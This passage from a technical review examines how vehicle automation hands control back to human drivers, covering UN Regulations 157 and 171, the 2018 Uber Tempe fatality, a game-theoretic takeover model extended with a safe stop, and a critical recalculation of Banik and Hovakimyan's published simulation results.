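For planned events, the rule sets the latest point for a takeover request by working backward from the event. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed covers 361 metres during the ten-second wait, then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It must therefore make its request at least 524 metres before the exit, 19 seconds before it would come to rest. At 60 km/h, the distance is 201 metres.

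An obstacle can appear without such notice, so the automation must be able to handle it alone. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. In the simulator scene at the start, the driver had eight seconds at 110 km/h, or 244 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared would stop the car in 117 metres. A car that met the regulation would therefore have had to stop by itself if the driver did nothing. A driver who took the wheel and pulled out could still have hit the first fast car.

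In the experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, automated driving ended when the time budget of 4, 8 or 12 seconds ran out, even if the participant had not responded. Cars on the road are not allowed to end automated driving this way. Carmakers can still adapt the time budget to the driver, but mainly by issuing the takeover request earlier.

### Supervised assistance

Level 2 systems come under a different regulation, No. 171. Under its original version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the driver remains responsible throughout. The system must "aim to" detect the limits of what it can handle, but the manufacturer may declare limits that the system cannot detect, if it satisfies the approval authority that this is safe. A driver may therefore have to intervene without a request from the system.

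The timed requests in this regulation check whether the driver is paying attention. These are the latest times each request may come at speeds above 10 km/h.

| | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Order to steer without assistance | 13 s | None required |
| Car begins its response to an unavailable driver | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

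The response ends in a safe stop. If the car has to begin a safe stop more than once, the driver cannot use the system for the rest of the drive.

A driver needs at most 50 newtons of force on the steering control to override such a system, roughly the weight of five litres of water. In the takeover game, this means the override probability p is close to 1. The greater risk is that, without a request, the driver won't notice the need to act. According to the regulation, driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

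One requirement does resemble the games. Manufacturers must prevent the system from flickering between active and standby, as takeover costs do in the games.

The rules for supervised systems are loosening. Governments adopted a further version of the regulation in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. During the drafting, Norway objected that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. China asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions. The chair of the drafting group replied that the new version added uses and did not correct safety deficiencies.

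GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would let cars omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways. The proposal was due for a vote in November 2026.

### A change of control that came too late

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while a human operator supervised. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its report in 2019.

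The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, by design, waited one second before responding in case of a false alarm. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automation, and braked only after the impact.

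The investigators gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a personal phone. They also blamed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators.

In the takeover game, a lead of 0.2 seconds is two steps, enough for a handoff and some steering. The control state at impact would be H, as if a human had been driving. A record of who was in control would be misleading unless it also showed when the request came and what the driver did before it.

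Regulation No. 157 closes part of this gap, though it would not allow automated driving on a road open to pedestrians. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching off the automation until the danger has passed, so the driver can grab the wheel at the last moment without necessarily cancelling the braking. The attention timers for Level 2 might have helped less. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before, so a request at the five-second limit would have come just as the operator looked up.

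### Driverless services and the next regulation

Passengers in a driverless taxi are not expected to take over. As Feng points out, a passenger can choose the destination and state preferences without being available to drive. The game then has no transfer from A to H, and the automation can only continue or stop.

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved rules that cover such vehicles as well as Level 3 cars. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. A feature that needs one must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the person is absent or does not respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition".

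Draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this condition as a full stop with the parking brake on. The rules specify when the vehicle must reach it but let the manufacturer decide how. SAE International has proposed wording that would require both types of feature to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

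These rules are not yet in force as a United Nations regulation. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) estimated that they would take effect in about a month, but governments have six months to object under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

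The forum also approved a parallel text for countries such as the United States that work under a different agreement. Each of these countries has to start its own process for adopting the text, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

Regulation No. 157 will remain in force after the new regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed amendment that would exempt only lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules. Further amendments to No. 157 are due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

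Few Level 3 cars have reached customers. Honda began leasing 100 cars with a traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021. In December 2021, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation No. 157 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and it raised the limit to 95 km/h in 2024. BMW introduced a 60 km/h system in its 7 Series in 2024. Mercedes-Benz then left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class presented in January 2026 and shifted its focus to supervised assistance.

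### Adding the safe stop to the game

The published takeover games have no safe stop, so they need a third control state, S, to match the Level 3 rule. In this state, the car is carrying out its minimal risk manoeuvre or has stopped. The games also need a clock that records how long the takeover request has been open.

| Control state now | If the driver stays idle | If the driver takes over |
|---|---|---|
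| A, no request open | A | H with probability p |
| A, request open for less than 10 s | A, and the clock advances | H |
| A, request open for 10 s | S | H |
| S | S | H |

The table assumes the car stops as soon as the rule allows and accepts every attempt made during a request. The car cannot return from S to A, because the automation stays off until the next engine start.

The effect on the players' choices is easiest to see if one long step covers the whole wait. Let vS be the cost-to-go if the car makes a safe stop. While the automation is driving, the four costs are:

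| | Automation idle | Automation acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Human idle** | vA | vS + a |
| **Human acts** | vA − pD + h | vH + h + a |

Only the top right entry is new. In the published game it is vA + a.

Take the earlier takeover costs of h = 0.35 and a = 0.2, with an unreliable override (p = 0.1) and a cost gap D of 3. Suppose a safe stop would cost 1.5 more than human driving. Measured from the cost of human driving, the four pairs cost:

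| Pair of actions | Published game | With a safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| Both idle | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Automation requests alone | 3.20 | 1.70 |
| Human overrides | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Handoff | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The published game can settle in an equilibrium where each player's payoff is 3.00. When the safe stop is added, the automation does better by requesting a handoff, even if the driver ignores the request. The driver then does better by responding, so the handoff is the only equilibrium.

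The safe stop also means that a request the driver ignores can be an equilibrium. Suppose the driver is fast asleep and h is 5. A handoff now costs 5.20, so in the only equilibrium the automation makes its request, the driver ignores it, and the automation stops the car at a cost of 1.70.

A dangerous stopping place can bring the coordination failure back. If the car would have to stop in a live lane and vS were 20 above vH, the automation's best response to a driver who does not answer would be to keep driving. Regulation No. 157 removes that option by requiring the automation to request a takeover, and eventually stop, once it detects roadworks it cannot handle. Only the right-hand column of the table then remains. The driver compares taking over with being stopped, and answers if vS − vH is greater than h.

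The clock needs 100 steps of a tenth of a second each. At 130 km/h, the wait and the braking together last 190 steps, so the 30-step horizon of the lane-keeping example would end long before the car stopped. The safe stop also carries a penalty even when the car is perfectly centred in its lane, so the method that stores one number per driver cannot be used.

Another problem is that if the driver is still better off with automated driving during the wait, the best plan in this game is to answer at the last possible step. A real driver who tried this and was slightly late would trigger the stop. The preparation stages suggested earlier would fix this, because a driver whose response time is uncertain has a reason to begin early.

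### What each approach needs to know

A car following the Level 3 rule has to detect certain events and failures, check the driver's seat, belt, hands and eyes, and track elapsed time. It does not have to estimate how well the driver would handle the road. A takeover game requires that estimate as well as h, a and p, and no sensor measures any of these directly.

The rule is simple, but it requires the car to request a takeover when it detects a listed event, even if the driver would cope worse than the automation. In that case, the best action in a takeover game could be to make no request, which would break the regulation.

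Drivers can learn the Level 3 sequence of alerts. The steering override is less predictable because the force and duration it requires must vary with how attentive the driver appears. The advice from a takeover game depends on future costs that the driver cannot see, and a slight change in the car's angle can reverse that advice.

An inspector can test the Level 3 rule on a track by ignoring the request, timing the alerts and measuring the braking. The regulation combines such tests with drives on public roads and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. An inspector could also check that a takeover game hands over control when D reaches 0.55, but no track test could show that 0.35 is the right takeover cost for the person who buys the car. If the software kept learning costs after the sale, the approved behaviour might change.

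The new regulation leaves more room for such a method because it sets a safety standard without dictating the engineering. UN News describes the standard as performing at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must support their case with audited safety management, simulations, track tests and road trials, and monitor their vehicles after sale. A carmaker that used a takeover game would have to justify the game's cost estimates as part of that evidence.

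The car could use the fixed rule to set the latest moment for a request and use the game only to make the request earlier, which would limit how much depends on those estimates. At 130 km/h, it would still have to request a takeover at least 524 metres before the exit, but it could do so a kilometre ahead if the driver usually responds slowly.

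## Equilibrium policies tested against simpler switching rules

Using a game to time takeover requests is worthwhile only if it does better than a simple rule. Banik and Hovakimyan have published three tests of their cooperative games. All three are computer simulations without a human driver, and in each the policy is given the exact costs, vehicle equations and value of p.

### A path with one bend

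In the *Flip Co-op* test, a vehicle drives along a straight, through a left-hand bend and along another straight. All the costs rise along the first straight, peak in the bend and fall afterwards. The human's costs are higher than the automation's. The automation's steering has less effect on the vehicle than the human's. The override probability p is 0.1 on the straights and 0.8 in the bend.

Banik and Hovakimyan describe two policies, which they obtained in two versions of the test.

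| | If the human is driving | If the automation is driving |
|---|---|---|
| **Version a** | Human keeps control on the first straight, hands over in the bend and regains control at the end | Human takes over on the first straight, and nobody acts after that |
| **Version b** | Human keeps control until a handoff near the end | Human takes over almost at once and keeps control for most of the path |

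The description of version a contradicts itself. Once the human has handed over control in the bend, the automation is driving, so the right-hand column applies. That column contains no takeover on the last straight, so the human cannot regain control there. The description more likely means that a human who was still driving on the last straight would keep control.

If the human's takeover cost is higher than the automation's, the early takeover in version a makes sense only as a handoff. The critical value of p is then above one half, so at p = 0.1 the human should never override alone.

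Banik and Hovakimyan conclude from the results that the framework is effective. But they do not report the value of the cost function for either policy, or for the simpler alternatives of letting one party drive throughout or changing drivers at the start of the bend. The test shows that the method can produce different plans for different inputs, but not whether those plans are good.

### Lane keeping at 15 metres per second

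The lane-keeping test in *Flip-Team* compares costs. It uses the car, steering laws and costs from the earlier lane-keeping example, with p set to 0.6 and a stated horizon of 30 steps. One rival policy switches who is driving every ten steps, and the other two never switch.

Banik and Hovakimyan score each policy by its worst case, which is the highest total cost over all starting errors of length 1. This length counts a metre of offset the same as a radian of angle.

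| Policy | Worst-case cost | Change from automation only | Change from human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 270.19 | | +21.4% |
| Human only | 222.54 | −17.6% | |
| Switch every ten steps | 230.20 | −14.8% | +3.4% |
| Flip-Team, automation starts | 219.79 | −18.65% | −1.2% |
| Flip-Team, human starts | 219.54 | −18.75% | −1.3% |

The main result is an 18.65% reduction compared with automation only. Letting the human drive the whole way achieves nearly all of that reduction, and the equilibrium policy adds a little over 1%.

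The figures do not seem to come from a 30-step horizon. Recalculating the two single-driver costs from the printed matrices, with terminal costs equal to running costs, gives 270.19 and 222.54 for 20 steps, and about 350 and 299 for 30 steps.

Under the same 20-step assumptions, a simple timetable does better than the game. If the human drives for the first 1.3 seconds and then hands over once, the worst-case cost is about 212.6 including the handoff, 3% below the better Flip-Team result. The published method does not find this plan because it does not search for the lowest worst-case cost. The Flip-Team figures also come from a policy that takes the same action wherever the car is, and the comparison does not include a policy that uses the car's actual offset and angle.

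### What the worst case leaves out

The worst starting error is almost entirely one of angle, such as a car pointing 5.7 degrees away from the lane direction while less than a centimetre off centre. For a car one metre off centre and pointing straight ahead, the ranking reverses, and the total cost over 20 steps is about 14.2 for human driving and about 8.8 for automated driving.

At half a metre off centre, human-only driving has a lower cost than the automation alone only if the car points more than about 8 degrees back towards the centre or 11.5 degrees away from it. At 8 degrees the car is already moving sideways at about 2 metres per second, so the automation would have been the stronger baseline for ordinary lane-keeping errors. A lower worst-case cost does not imply a lower cost from every starting point, so it does not establish Banik and Hovakimyan's claim that switching "improves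 performance uniformly across the state space".

Both steering laws are also poor. When the car starts half a metre to one side, the simulated human swings it 44 centimetres to the other side within 0.9 seconds, and the automation does the same in 1.2 seconds. Making the automation correct angle errors five times as strongly would cut its worst-case cost from 270 to about 41, even with no human involved. Such steering might feel harsh, and the cost function does not penalize steering effort. Even so, a designer with this car should fix the steering before working on takeovers.

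### A drone descending to its target altitude

The third test, from Banik and Hovakimyan's drone paper, is a simulation of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves only up and down and has three seconds to settle at a target altitude. The human's controller corrects errors faster than the automation's, but at a higher cost. A takeover action costs 0.3 times the squared length of x for the human and 0.2 times for the automation, where x is the vector of altitude error and vertical speed. The override probability is 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the last eight.

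They ran 1,000 flights with random starting errors, drawing each of the two numbers in x from a distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. These starting values do not quite match their description of a drone that begins in a hover above its target, since the average drone is climbing at the start and about 16% start below the target.

| Strategy | Average cost | Changes of control | Time under human control |
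|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost of 40.5 is 6% below that of human-only control and 11% below that of automation-only control. The paper's conclusion gives the savings as 35% and 47%, but those would require costs of 62.3 for human-only control and 76.4 for automation-only control. The 6% and 11% figures follow from the table and also appear in the results section, so they are the ones to use.

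Even the 6% is uncertain. If costs are roughly proportional to the squared starting error, they vary so much between flights that an average over 1,000 flights has a standard error of about 1.2. A difference of 2.7 could then be partly due to chance, unless every strategy flew from the same 1,000 starting points, which Banik and Hovakimyan do not specify.

### Overrides that should have been handoffs

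A smaller discrepancy concerns the human's share of the flight, which is 56% in the table and 59% in the conclusion. Both numbers make sense if the automation starts in control and the human tries to override at every step until an attempt succeeds. The automation then flies for 3.3 steps on average before the human gets control. The human's share is 56% if the human hands back control at step 20 and 59% if at step 21.

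If the simulation did that, it relied on overrides in the first nine steps, where p is below its critical value and a handoff would be better. With the average starting error, a handoff carries a penalty of 2.0 and an override attempt carries a penalty of 1.2. The penalty for 3.3 attempts would be about 3.9 if the error stayed the same size, and the automation would be flying in the meantime. A corrected Flip-Team policy should therefore score better than 40.5.

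The comparison with human-only control also puts Flip-Team at a slight disadvantage, because it apparently incurred a penalty for switching control to the human, while the human-only flights began with the human already in control.

However, the test omits the simplest alternative, a fixed timetable. The published drone policy ignores the drone's current state, so it amounts to a timetable that puts the human in control early and hands control back around step 21. A designer could find a good timetable without game theory by trying each of the 30 possible steps for handing back.

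### Why the error threshold did so badly

The threshold rule gives the human control when the length of x is above 1.0 and gives the automation control when it is below. Its cost was higher than that of leaving either party in charge for the whole flight. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary transitions, but the rule switched control only 0.92 times per flight, about half as often as Flip-Team.

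A threshold rule gives control to the human while the error is large and to the automation once it is small. Flip-Team also flies with the human first and the automation later, so the threshold rule's order is not obviously bad.

Part of the problem could be that takeover costs grow with the squared error, which penalizes any rule that waits for a large error before acting. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a single handoff would have to happen at a squared error of about 19 to account for the extra 9.7 over automation only, and the average squared error at the start is 4. Failed overrides may also have added to the total, since each one has a cost but does not count as a change of control. The paper does not report whether the threshold rule needed overrides to bring in the human.

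Whatever the cause, 1.0 was a bad threshold. The human always flies when the threshold is zero, and the automation always flies when it is very high. A designer who tuned the threshold could therefore always match one of the single-party strategies, at a cost of 43.2 if the human starts in control or 45.6 if the automation does. The 55.3 comes from one untuned threshold, so it is weak evidence about threshold rules in general.

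The rule also had no gap between the levels for switching in each direction, unlike Flip-Team. Good threshold rules have a similar gap, as a thermostat does, to prevent rapid switching back and forth. The torque threshold used by George and colleagues had a delay for the same purpose, which made the automation wait before it could resume control.

### What a fair comparison would need

If a policy exactly minimizes a known cost function, no other policy can achieve a lower cost on it. A simulation that scores policies on that same function can therefore only measure how large the advantage is. Testing whether the game is useful requires conditions in which its assumptions can be violated.

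The threshold rule should have two levels, for example giving control to the human when the car is 60 centimetres from the lane centre and taking it back at 20. The experimenters should choose both these levels and the game's costs on one set of road scenes, then test them on another. The comparison should also include a fixed timetable with one change of driver, since it is easy to build and did well in the lane-keeping recalculation.

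The equilibrium policy should also be tested against a fixed time budget, a rule that always requests a takeover a set time before the automation reaches its limit, such as the seven seconds common in experiments. Liang and colleagues note that a very long budget can make drivers less alert, so it is not necessarily safer. Their adaptive time budget would be a harder baseline to beat and, like the equilibrium policy, it adjusts to the driver.

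All the published tests give the policy the true value of p, but a wrong estimate can raise the cost. In the earlier example, with the automation driving and a cost gap of 0.6, software that estimates p at 0.8 relies on an override. If the true value is 0.4, the cost is 0.16 higher than with a handoff. In the reverse case, the software chooses a handoff, and the cost is 0.08 higher than with an override. Overestimating p is twice as harmful here, so a test should include errors in both directions.

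The lane-keeping and drone horizons are at most three seconds, shorter than many measured takeover times. A simulation should run for at least 20 or 30 seconds and draw each transfer delay from measured takeover times. Wang and Zhou describe an argument by Eriksson and Stanton that researchers should report the full distribution of these times. The delays should also depend on how much notice the driver gets, since each extra second of notice lengthens the takeover by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, according to evidence cited by Sun and colleagues.

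The roadworks scene that Sun and colleagues used would suit a test with human participants. In their simulator, pressing the brake switched the automation off immediately. A test of the takeover game would instead need to make some overrides fail and record every attempt, so that the researchers could compare the estimated p with the true one. Each participant should drive with every rule, in varying order.

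The rules should be scored on collisions, the shortest time to collision, unanswered requests and the number of takeovers, which would compare them more fairly than the game's own cost function. Drivers' opinions also matter, and George and colleagues provide questions on whether people felt safe, sufficiently in control and responsible for the driving.

### Tests since August 2026

Between August and early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Banik and Hovakimyan list experiments with people as future work. In their demonstration summary, they report that learned switching policies beat "fixed-authority baselines", which presumably means leaving one party in charge. They call the results preliminary and give no numbers. The drone paper also refers to an extended technical report with tests of two-dimensional navigation and remote operation.

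Two recent studies use similar methods but address different subjects. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), people use a game controller to guide a robot that retrieves objects. The study compares a new way of sharing authority with two existing methods, one of which shifts authority from the machine to the human according to the distance from the goal. It measures retrieval time, the amount of human input, and operators' reported sense of control. The new method changes authority gradually, so the results would not apply directly to takeovers.

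*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) moves from simulation to physical model cars crossing an intersection without human drivers. Computing a decision took at most 0.76 milliseconds, well within the 10 milliseconds available. Coordination was harder because, when both cars played a symmetric Nash game, each could yield to the other and neither would move. Making one car the leader and the other the follower settled who went first, but if both acted as leader, they could collide. A driver and an automation that both stay idle are in a similar deadlock, which a simulation cannot reveal if it always picks the best pair of actions for them.
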